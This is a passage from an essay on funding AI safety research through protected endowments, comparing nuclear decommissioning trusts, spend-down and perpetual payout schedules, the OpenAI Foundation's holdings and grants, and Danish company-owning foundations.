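Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is also weaker protection than it may look. Lichtenberg reports that it holds 846.8 million Anthropic shares, which were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund is a separate legal entity, but Anthropic wholly owns it, so Anthropic's creditors could claim the company's interest in it. That interest might be worth little by then, because stockholders are paid last in a bankruptcy and an insolvent company's shares are usually worth almost nothing.

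### Nuclear decommissioning trusts

American nuclear operators must set money aside for safety. When a reactor closes, someone has to dismantle it and remove the radioactive material, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars and earns nothing. An operator that waited until then to set aside the money might no longer have it, or might no longer exist. Since 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has required operators to show that the money will be available.

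Most operators do this with a trust. They can pay in the full amount at the start or build it up over the reactor's life, but either way the money must be separate from the operator's assets and outside its administrative control. The NRC also accepts some guarantees, such as insurance or a surety bond, in which another company promises to pay.

The NRC's formula sets a minimum amount. For a large pressurized-water reactor, the most common American type, it starts at $105 million in 1986 dollars and multiplies that by at least

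0.65*L* + 0.13*E* + 0.22*B*,

where *L*, *E* and *B* measure how much the costs of labor, energy and burying radioactive waste have risen since 1986. Suppose labor and energy cost three times as much as they did then, and burial costs twelve times as much. The multiplier is 1.95 + 0.39 + 2.64 = 4.98, and the minimum is about $523 million. If the formula had used consumer prices, which have roughly tripled since 1986, the minimum would be only $315 million, and the fund could fall far short of paying for the work.

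Operators may assume their funds will earn up to 2 percent a year after inflation, unless the authority that sets their prices has approved a different rate. At 2 percent, a fund with 20 years to go would need $352 million to meet the $523 million target. Operators report their balances to the NRC at least every two years, and more often as a reactor nears closure. After the 2008 crash, the NRC asked the owners of 18 nuclear plants how they would deal with the losses in their funds.

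The NRC controls withdrawals too. An operator can use 3 percent of the minimum amount for planning, and another 20 percent once the reactor has closed and the NRC has had its plans for 90 days. To spend more, it must submit a detailed cost estimate for the site. The rules are stricter still for operators whose prices no public authority sets. Their trusts can't invest directly in the operator's own securities or those of other reactor owners, a rule that a fund like Anthropic's, made up of its founder's own shares, would break. These operators must also notify the NRC before changing the trust's terms in any important way.

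These trusts have held up in bankruptcy. Pacific Gas and Electric, which runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing claims from deadly wildfires that far exceeded what it could easily pay. It had about $3 billion in decommissioning trusts, and the money stayed there. A safety account on the company's own books would have been available to its creditors.

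The main weakness has been the regulator's power to make exceptions. In 2015 the NRC let the owner of the closed Vermont Yankee reactor use decommissioning money to manage spent fuel, which the agency's rules did not count as decommissioning. Vermont objected that this could leave too little for the cleanup. The exception had a good reason, since spent fuel has to be stored safely, but it shows how a protected fund can be used to pay for related expenses. At an AI developer, the related expense might be security or customer support for a model that had started to misbehave.

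The nuclear system also avoids the competitive problem, which no single AI developer can do. Every reactor owner has to meet the requirement, and many utilities recovered the cost through the prices that state regulators let them charge, so an operator didn't fall behind its rivals by paying into the trust. An AI developer that gave away several billion dollars for safety research would have that much less to spend on chips, and its competitors wouldn't have to do the same.

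Decommissioning is also much easier to fund than safety research. Engineers know what a dismantled reactor looks like and can estimate the cost. If the operator disappears, the reactor will still be there, and contractors can use the trust's money to dismantle it. Safety research has no finished state whose cost can be estimated, and researchers need the developer's cooperation while its models are still changing.

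### What outside money cannot secure

The unreleased models that safety researchers need to study are also becoming research tools. Anthropic says in its filing that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An outside team without the latest internal model may therefore work more slowly than the people whose claims it is checking, even if it pays higher salaries.

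A fund could rent chips from a cloud provider, but that wouldn't let its researchers run a model that the developer keeps on its own systems. They would need computing capacity on those systems, which customers and capability researchers also want. The developer could promise the fund a fixed amount of capacity by contract when it made the gift. Without that promise, the fund's researchers might have to wait for capacity even if the fund had plenty of money.

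Money doesn't give anyone authority over releases either. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement at Anthropic for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough. But the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted that power in a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, who was reviewing its plan to restructure and could have opposed it. A gift to a research fund wouldn't have created that power unless OpenAI had agreed to it as a condition.

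## How large would the fund have to be, and should it last forever?

The principal a fund needs is the yearly budget it supports divided by its payout rate. A safety team that costs $1 billion a year needs a $20 billion fund ($1 billion ÷ 0.05) if the trustees pay out 5 percent a year. It needs $40 billion if they pay out only 2.5 percent, the rate at which the median fund kept its value in Dybvig's volatile example.

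### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic has published enough to allow a rough estimate for a real developer. It has not said what its safety research costs in dollars, so the estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Research takes 70 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. In the first half of 2026 most of the bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.
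- Safety takes 6 percent of research compute all year round, as it did in one week of July 2026.
- A unit of compute costs the safety team the same as it costs everyone else at the company.
- The fund pays out 5 percent a year.

The answer then depends on which period supplies the compute bill.

| Compute bill | Per year | Research (70%) | Safety (6% of research) | Fund needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
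| Second quarter of 2026, times four | $22.4 billion | $15.7 billion | $0.94 billion | $19 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $39.5 billion | $27.6 billion | $1.66 billion | $33 billion |
| Signed contracts, October 2027 to 2030, yearly average | $116 billion | $81 billion | $4.9 billion | $98 billion |

The first row uses the $5.6 billion that Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The fund Anthropic would need grew by $14 billion in the three months between the first row and the second, partly because Anthropic bought compute in a hurry. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute was on short-term terms, which Anthropic says cost it significantly more than its multi-year contracts.

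The last row is based on Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of commitments to its suppliers. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The investment researcher Sacra puts the amount due before 2031 at $447.5 billion in its company profile, *Anthropic*. Subtracting the first year's $70 billion leaves about $378 billion due over the 39 months from October 2027 to the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year.

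The fund would have to cover salaries as well as compute. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the same period. Because that exceeds the total, the $9.7 billion is probably the entire research and development expense, including salaries.

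If so, it gives a rough idea of what the researchers cost. Serving customers took $2.4 billion of the compute bill, which leaves at most $6.5 billion for research. Staff and other research costs would then account for the remaining $3.2 billion, or $6.4 billion over a full year. If safety's share of those costs is also 6 percent, that adds about $380 million a year to the safety budget and nearly $8 billion to the fund. The true figure may be higher, because safety research probably has a larger share of Anthropic's people than of its chips. Together with the third quarter's compute, these costs bring the safety budget to roughly $2 billion a year and the fund to roughly $40 billion.

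On paper, Anthropic could give away $40 billion and still pay a year of its compute contracts without earning anything from customers. Sacra reports that the company had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on September 30, 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that by late October it had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion of it. Its share offering in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

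Anthropic's directors would have good reasons to refuse, though. The gift would be larger than the company's $33.2 billion revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and would pay for about a year of compute at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic also needs the cash, because it owes much of the money under its compute contracts whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. It warns in its filing that it has to expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. A gift would probably also worsen its reported results, since $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations helped turn a profit of $974 million in the second quarter into an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

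### How quickly the fund would fall behind

Even a fund of the right size would soon be too small. Suppose the payout starts at 6 percent of a developer's research spending and grows by 3 percent a year, while research spending doubles every year. After three years, safety's share is

6% × (1.03 ÷ 2)³ = 0.8%.

The fund would still meet Tobin's standard. To hold the share at 6 percent from investment returns alone, the fund would have to earn about 105 percent a year.

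Doubling each year is slower than the recent growth in leading developers' compute spending. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Sacra reports similar growth for Anthropic, from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026. These rates cover all compute, so applying them to research assumes that research's share stays constant.

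| Yearly growth in research spending | Safety share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.1% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 2 times | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 3 times | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 times | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The fourfold annual growth in the bottom row can't last. Three more years of it would take Anthropic's compute bill to $2.5 trillion a year, more than any plausible customer base would pay. The top row is closer to what Anthropic has already signed, which implies growth of roughly 50 percent a year from the third quarter's rate to an average of $116 billion a year around 2029. That is more a minimum than a forecast, because Anthropic can sign more contracts, and Mowshowitz expects that it will need to. Even at that rate, the fund's share would fall by two-thirds in three years.

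A company could top up the fund every year, but managers would then decide each year whether to contribute, and the safety team would again depend on the annual budget round, which the fund was meant to prevent. If the fund held shares in the developer, their value might grow along with the developer's spending, though shares bring other problems. The mismatch between the fund's growth and the growth in AI spending would ease if that spending levelled off, since a fund sized at that point could cover the same share of it for decades.

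### Dollars and compute

The safety share falls at the same rate whether it is measured in dollars or chips, as long as the fund and the developer pay the same prices. The amount of research the fund can support need not fall with it, because a dollar has been buying more compute over time.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a sense of the difference. Anthropic's spending on cloud computing rose from about $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025, or 2.7 times. Its capacity rose from the equivalent of about 209,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2024 to between 1.1 and 1.3 million a year later, or at least five times. The comparison is rough because it sets annual spending against year-end capacity, and the later capacity estimate relies on a leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic. Rental prices showed a similar trend, with an H100 on a one-year contract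 falling from around $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024.

Suppose the price of compute falls by 30 percent a year and a developer doubles its research spending every year. After three years, a payout that grows by 3 percent a year would buy about 3.2 times as much compute as it did at the start, while the developer's research budget would buy about 23 times as much. The payout would have fallen from 6 percent of research spending to 0.8 percent. Whether the safety team is better or worse off depends on what it studies. A team that wants to understand how a model of fixed size represents a false statement could do about three times as many experiments. A team that has to test the newest model for deception might use up its budget on a single thorough run, because the model had grown faster than the budget.

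The price of renting chips may not keep falling. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term capacity in 2026 because it needed more than it had reserved. A safety fund that rented chips only when its researchers asked for them would also pay that premium in quarters when chips were scarce.

### Why not endow the team with chips?

If the researchers need compute, a developer could try giving the fund chips instead of money. The first obstacle is that the developer may not own any. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Anthropic has begun a program of its own data centers, called Anthropic Direct, but Forlini reports that it will lease the compute there too. A developer that leases its compute could give the fund the remainder of a lease, which runs out on a known date.

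Any chips the fund owned would lose value quickly. If the rental price kept falling as it did between 2023 and 2024, a chip that earned $100 in its first year would earn about $29 in its fifth. It would also cost more to run than its replacement for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newer GB200 does about 2.5 times as much computing as an H100 for about 1.4 times the power, so a data center with a limited supply of electricity has a reason to replace H100s that still work.

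Trustees who wanted to preserve a principal made of chips would therefore have to spend most of each year's rent on new chips before funding any research. They would also hold a single kind of asset that, like the developer's own shares, could lose value just when the safety budget was under most pressure.

The one advantage of owning chips is that the fund would still have compute in a shortage, when a fund holding cash might be outbid. But trustees can get most of that protection by holding ordinary investments and reserving capacity under multi-year contracts, which they can let lapse when better chips arrive.

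### Spending the principal too

Tobin's principle that an endowment should treat generations equally is a weak reason to preserve a safety fund's principal. If the dangerous period comes when developers first build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, the research has to be ready by then. Money left over afterwards may be useless if things have gone badly, or much less necessary if somebody has solved the problem.

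A fund that may use up its principal can pay out far more. The yearly payout is

payout = *P* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ),

where *P* is the principal, *r* is the investment return and *n* is the number of years the money has to last. With $20 billion and a return of 5 percent after inflation:

| How long the fund lasts | Payout per year |
|---|---|
| 4 years | $5.6 billion |
| 10 years | $2.6 billion |
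| 20 years | $1.6 billion |
| Forever | $1.0 billion |

If the decisive period ended after four years, the perpetual fund would have spent $4 billion on research and still have its original $20 billion, while the spend-down fund would have spent more than $22 billion on research.

By the same arithmetic, a temporary fund would be much cheaper for the developer than a permanent one. Anthropic's estimated safety budget of $2 billion a year would need a $40 billion fund to last forever, but only about $7 billion to last four years. A four-year fund that paid $2 billion in the first year and doubled its payout in each of the next three would need about $26 billion at the start, still well below $40 billion. Safety's share would stay at 6 percent throughout if research spending also doubled each year. If research spending tripled each year instead, maintaining that share for four years would take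 $67 billion.

A spend-down fund can't support a team in the fifth year. If the hard part of the problem is still ahead when the money runs out, the researchers will again depend on whatever the developer chooses to give them.

### The argument for hurrying

In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The threshold is capabilities improving at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been investigating the company from the inside. It found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI doing AI research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

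Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must have increased research labor to produce this faster pace. A model's capabilities depend on the compute used to train it and on how well its designers use that compute. AI can directly speed up only the second, so the pace of new ideas must have risen by more than the overall pace, perhaps two to three times. Finding ideas takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter about equally, doubling or tripling the pace of new ideas takes four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

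Cotra writes that if this acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Shortages of compute or of good ideas could slow progress down again. Cotra also works at METR but saw only the public version of its report, which leaves out most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Still, if the extrapolation is right, a perpetual fund that opened today would have made one payout by the time superintelligence arrived.

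Trustees don't need to believe the most extreme forecast to conclude that 5 percent is too little. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of a single funder who wants AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) to go well. Each year the funder divides its money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. In simplified form, the funder tries to maximize

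the sum over all years of (chance that AGI arrives that year) × (chance that it goes well, given the research and influence built up by then).

The second chance follows an S-shaped curve, so a little preparation hardly helps, a moderate amount helps a great deal, and adding more after some point makes little difference. The table shows roughly what percentage of its capital the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

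| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Only the bottom right corner looks like an endowment. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is expected soon, because the funder has to get up the steep part of the curve while there is time, but it is a reason to save more if AGI is a long way off.

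Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedule was usually 5 to 15 percent better than spending exactly what the capital earned. But spending the growth meant spending much more than a university does, because their funder's capital grew by 20 percent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 percent. Their funder who spends a constant 4 percent is a closer match to an endowment. The best schedule beat that one by 12 to 39 percent when AGI was due around 2030, and by 2 to 12 percent when it was due around 2050. These gains are proportional, so an improvement of 39 percent would turn a 20 percent chance of success into about 28 percent.

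Cook, who supplied most of the roughly 40 inputs, admits spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The model also leaves out research by anyone the funder doesn't pay, and it assumes that spending can't delay AGI. The direction of the result seems more reliable than the numbers. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* has all donors choose a spending rate once a decade and lets money left after AGI keep some value, but it also favors faster spending when AGI is closer. So does Gan's model of compute, which puts most of the extra safety work early.

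A simpler reason for spending quickly is that saved money may not survive. In work published in October 2022, Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion among donors in the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the field. More than half of it, $17 billion, was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month.

### The argument for waiting

Research progress grows more slowly than spending. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling yearly research spending speeds up progress by only 23 percent, because the best people and projects get funded first. The four-year version of the $20 billion fund spends 5.6 times as much per year as the perpetual version, but by that guess it makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. In four years, it would make as much progress as the perpetual fund would in 6.7 years.

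On this assumption, the choice depends on when the research is needed. If it has to be ready within six years, the spend-down fund gets more done, but from the seventh year on the perpetual fund is ahead and still has its principal. The year the perpetual fund overtakes depends a good deal on the guess about returns, and ranges from the fifth to the twelfth across the values Cook and Corlouer consider plausible.

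A sudden increase in funding would strain the field further. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models the donations that might reach safety research as wealth from AI companies becomes available to give. In its main scenario, yearly funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028. Unused money grows to about $20 billion by 2032, and the field can't absorb the full amount until 2033. PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and it depends on guesses about share prices and donors' habits. But the four-year fund's payout of $5.6 billion would be six times what the whole field could responsibly use in 2028 under this scenario.

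A developer's own team is in a somewhat different position because much of its budget goes to compute. It can use another thousand chips next month, whereas a nonprofit that wants another hundred researchers has to find and train them. If Cotra is right about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, compute can also substitute for some of the researchers the team lacks. People still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and they would become the scarce resource, so money for them may be better spread over several years.

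Waiting also lets trustees learn what is worth funding. Cook and Corlouer guess that if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, only 1 to 30 percent of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful. Better AI assistants may also let each dollar buy more research later. But some research takes time that money can't shorten. A team testing whether a training method stays reliable over several generations of models has to wait for those generations to appear.

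Forecasts can be wrong in either direction, and a fund can't recover principal it has already spent. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median date of 2040 for AGI, with a quarter of the probability before 2030 and another quarter after 2072. The 2030 forecast looks better today, but a funder who was sure of it and thought the problem hard would have spent 35 percent a year and would now have only 18 percent of the original capital left, before investment returns. A funder who accepted the median and thought the problem was of medium difficulty would have spent 12 percent a year and would have 60 percent left for the period in which METR found research speeding up.

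The economist Philip Trammell has made the general case for patience. Most donors and governments want results soon, so they already pay for many present needs. A donor who values later results just as much can invest the money, let it grow, and spend it later on needs that others have left unmet. This argument is good for causes that will still exist in fifty years, but it weakens as the chance grows that the money will come too late.

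The best payout rate depends heavily on how soon safety spending might stop being useful. If each doubling of a year's budget does the same amount of good, and each year carries the same chance that the decisive moment passes and safety spending stops being useful, then the best payout rate equals that yearly chance. Someone who gives even odds that the moment will come within 3 years should spend about 23 percent of the fund a year. For even odds within 35 years, the rate is 2 percent. The usual 5 percent corresponds to even odds within 14 years, which was a mainstream estimate not long ago but is now a rather long one.

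### Funds with a closing date

Some foundations have closed on purpose. Chuck Feeney set up the Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982, and in 2002 its board decided to spend everything. It made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away about $8 billion. The long notice let the staff plan large final grants and warn the groups that relied on its money. The Gates Foundation had expected to close twenty years after Bill Gates's death, but in 2025 it announced that it would close at the end of 2045 and spend about $200 billion before then.

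Both foundations chose their own closing dates, and an error of a few years would not have done serious harm. The people running a safety fund face a deadline they can't control or foresee. If they set the closing date too late, money will be left unspent when it is needed. If they set it too early, the fund will close before the work is finished, and good researchers will start leaving a year or two before it does.

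Spending a high percentage of whatever remains each year avoids the need to name a date. At 23 percent a year and a 5 percent return, a $20 billion fund would pay $4.6 billion in the first year and $2.5 billion in the fourth, with $9 billion left in case the forecasts were wrong. The falling payout is awkward for a team whose company is growing, but if compute prices dropped by 30 percent a year, each year's payout would still buy about 17 percent more compute than the last. Salaries would need steadier funding, perhaps from a separate reserve.

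Trustees could also hold some money back for an emergency. Cook and Corlouer tested a "fire alarm", when the funder learns that AGI is close and can spend what it has saved. When the funder could spend a fifth of its money in the last year, the model's measure of success was 56 percent higher than with no alarm. Having an alarm also made it better to spend faster beforehand.

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress seems a natural trigger for a gift's terms to release extra principal, but people may disagree about whether the company has crossed it. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold, while Cotra, reading METR's report in the same week, thought it already had. A developer could also delay the announcement to avoid drawing attention to the danger, so the terms should leave that judgment to someone outside the company who can see the unredacted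 evidence.

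## How close do existing outside funds come to a safety endowment?

The largest fund attached to any AI developer belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, roughly four times what a permanent fund for Anthropic's safety research would need. But the foundation's grants range from Alzheimer's research to local journalism, and its purpose is not to pay for a safety team.

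### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and gives away

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. When it reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit kept control of the business and received a direct stake of about 26 percent. By the end of the year that stake was worth $140.2 billion, and the nonprofit also had rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit had started the year with about $14 million on hand.

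The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that nearly all of it went to 208 community nonprofits, for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. The head of another large foundation called this "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). An average university with the same year-end assets would have paid out about 200 times as much, although the foundation had held its new stake for only about two months.

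The figures for 2026 are a better guide. In March, Bret Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December, it had approved $1 billion in commitments in eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

| | Per year | Percentage of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
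| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Commitments in 2026, at the pace of those eight months | $1.5 billion | 0.9% |
| Payout at the average university's rate | $8.2 billion | 4.9% |

The 0.9 percent is probably too high, because the stake has almost certainly gained value since 2025 and the foundation may pay some of the commitments over several years.

The foundation has also pledged $25 billion to two causes, curing diseases and "AI resilience", its name for work on the risks of AI. It hasn't said when it will spend the money, whereas OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute had a four-year term. A university with the same assets would pay out $25 billion in about three years. At $1.5 billion a year, the foundation would need almost 17 years, even if every grant it made counted toward the pledge.

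Besides making grants, the foundation could serve its mission by using its control of OpenAI to make a model safer, which would not appear on any tax form. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Fortune (2026) that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as where the money goes.

### How much goes to AI safety

The foundation has given no separate figure for research on the safety of AI models. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's AI resilience program, wrote that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. It covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and model safety. An equal split among the four would give model safety about $33 million, but the foundation may have divided the money quite differently. Even the whole $130 million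 would cover only about three and a half weeks of Anthropic's estimated safety budget of $2 billion a year.

Other programs have received similar sums. The foundation announced $100 million for Alzheimer's and related research in April. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September. Another $50 million went to 163 community groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

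The model safety money is for independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Zaremba reasons that AI companies already invest substantially in the safety of their own models, so the foundation should strengthen the institutions around them. That is a sensible use of outside money, but even a much larger program could leave OpenAI's own safety researchers dependent on the company's budget.

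### Why no minimum payout applies

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, not a private foundation. Private foundations usually get their money from one family or company, while public charities usually have to show broader support or do a particular kind of work, such as running a hospital. Ellen Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that OpenAI's nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity after the 2025 reorganization, although some commentators thought the reorganization had made it a private foundation.

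The difference is worth billions of dollars a year to potential grantees. A public charity has no minimum payout, but a private foundation would have to pay out 5 percent of its investment assets each year. That would be more than $8 billion if all the OpenAI holdings counted.

The classification also helps the foundation keep its shares. Since 1969, US tax law has generally barred a private foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. A private foundation might have had to sell part of a stake like this one. As a public charity, the OpenAI Foundation can keep the shares and decide for itself how much to give away.

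### A permanent charity without a spending rule

The OpenAI Foundation clearly has only one of an endowment's four features, an unlimited life. It has published no formula for its yearly spending. The $1 billion was a target for one year, and a research group that received a grant in 2026 has no rule it can use to predict what it might receive in 2027.

The principal is safe from overspending for now because the foundation pays out so little. But no known donor restriction requires the directors to preserve it, and its value depends on a single company. The foundation's mission, to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, is also so broad that the directors could move money from model safety to medicine without changing it. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving technical alignment, whereas the foundation now regards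 alignment as one part of the problem. A donor who wanted the money to stay with alignment would need a much narrower restriction.

The foundation has strong legal separation from OpenAI. State attorneys general supervise it as a charity, and OpenAI's managers can't simply take its shares back. But in January 2026 the two boards shared all but one director, and Taylor chaired both. Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

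The OpenAI Foundation has since put Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, on its board and on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. Christiano can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote, so the foundation has another director who isn't responsible for the company's results. Most of the directors who sit on both boards would still have to leave one of them before the boards could be called independent.

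The foundation's treatment of its critics has been mixed. It gave $450,000 to PICO California, a community organizing network in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to all such charities, and PICO planned to keep pressing for more grants. But during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the internal communications of several nonprofits, including members of the coalition, and some of them saw this as intimidation. A safety researcher deciding whether to publish a result that embarrasses OpenAI would probably notice both the grant and the subpoenas.

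### Shares in the developer as principal

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, makes the foundation's case for holding OpenAI's shares. If OpenAI does well, the shares gain value and the foundation has more to spend on its charitable mission.

This answers one of the most serious objections to a safety endowment, that a conventional fund would soon be tiny compared with a developer's spending. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and $500 billion a year later. Its value roughly tripled, about as fast as You estimates its compute spending has been growing. Existing shareholders gained somewhat less because OpenAI issued new shares, but an ordinary portfolio would have fallen much further behind the company's spending.

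The same connection works in reverse. Suppose OpenAI falls behind a rival and its shares lose half their value. The foundation's stake would fall from $140 billion to $70 billion. Its rights to extra shares could become almost worthless, because they depend on the company's value reaching a milestone. A 5 percent payout would drop from about $8.4 billion to $3.5 billion, just when OpenAI's managers had the strongest reason to cut the company's own safety budget.

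Even without a crash, a single company's shares are a poor way to preserve principal. If their annual returns have a standard deviation of 60 percent, volatility drag takes about 18 percentage points a year off the average return. The shares would have to earn around 26 percent a year on average to cover the drag plus a 5 percent payout and 3 percent inflation.

Owning the shares also gives the foundation a financial interest in the decisions it may need to question. If its safety committee delayed a new model and OpenAI's shares fell by 5 percent, the foundation would lose $7 billion on paper, more than 50 times the $130 million in AI resilience grants. The directors can't keep the foundation's gains for themselves, but all their planned programs depend on those gains.

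A disaster would hurt the share price too, so the foundation has some financial reason to be careful. That reason is weaker for harms that fall mostly on other people and that OpenAI never has to pay for, and for research whose benefits would arrive years after the next share sale.

Other donors face the same risk. Stan estimates that $40 billion a year in giving depends on two AI companies' share listings. If investors lost confidence in AI, independent safety groups could find several of their largest funders short of money at once.

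Eyes on OpenAI wants the foundation to diversify. California set a precedent in the 1990s when it required nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit companies to preserve their charitable assets. Those assets went to new foundations with their own boards, such as the California Endowment.

The OpenAI Foundation could probably sell many of its shares without losing control of the company, because it has special rights to appoint the company's directors. It might have to sell slowly to avoid pushing down the price, and it would miss any later growth in the shares it sold. A sensible compromise might be to sell enough to cover several years of safety grants and hold that money in ordinary investments. The grants would then continue even if OpenAI's share price fell, and most of the principal could still grow with the company.

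### Danish foundations that own companies

Denmark has much more experience with industrial foundations, which are charities that control large businesses. The Carlsberg Foundation may be the nearest historical precedent for a company owner endowing the company's own research. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen opened the Carlsberg Laboratory in 1875, set up a foundation the next year to run it, and later left his brewery to the foundation. The laboratory's rules barred it from keeping important results secret. After one of its scientists worked out how to grow pure yeast in 1883, rival brewers could use the method too.

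The foundation still controls Carlsberg, but it has loosened the rule protecting its stake. Its charter long required it to own more than half of the company's shares. In 2007 it changed the charter so that it could own as little as a quarter of the capital, provided it kept a majority of the votes. Carlsberg could then issue new shares to pay for a major takeover while large brewers were buying one another.

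People most often compare OpenAI to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The foundation has about three-quarters of the company's votes but owns only a little over a quarter of its capital. In 2024 it awarded about 10 billion Danish kroner (roughly $1.5 billion) in grants, or about 1 percent of its assets of around a trillion kroner. The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 rate therefore looks low compared with a university's, but fairly ordinary compared with the Novo Nordisk Foundation's.

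The Novo Nordisk and OpenAI foundations differ greatly in where their cash comes from. Novo Nordisk pays dividends, which its foundation can spend without selling shares. OpenAI doesn't expect a profit before 2030, so its foundation will probably have to sell shares or borrow against them for some years.

Critics of OpenAI also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Novo Nordisk Foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants. The contrast in board independence had already weakened by the time the article appeared in January 2026, because competitive pressure had brought the foundation and the company closer together. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than half from their 2024 peak. In October 2025 the foundation demanded more extensive changes to the company's board than the board wanted.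 The chair and the other independent directors stepped down, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, became chair of the company as well.

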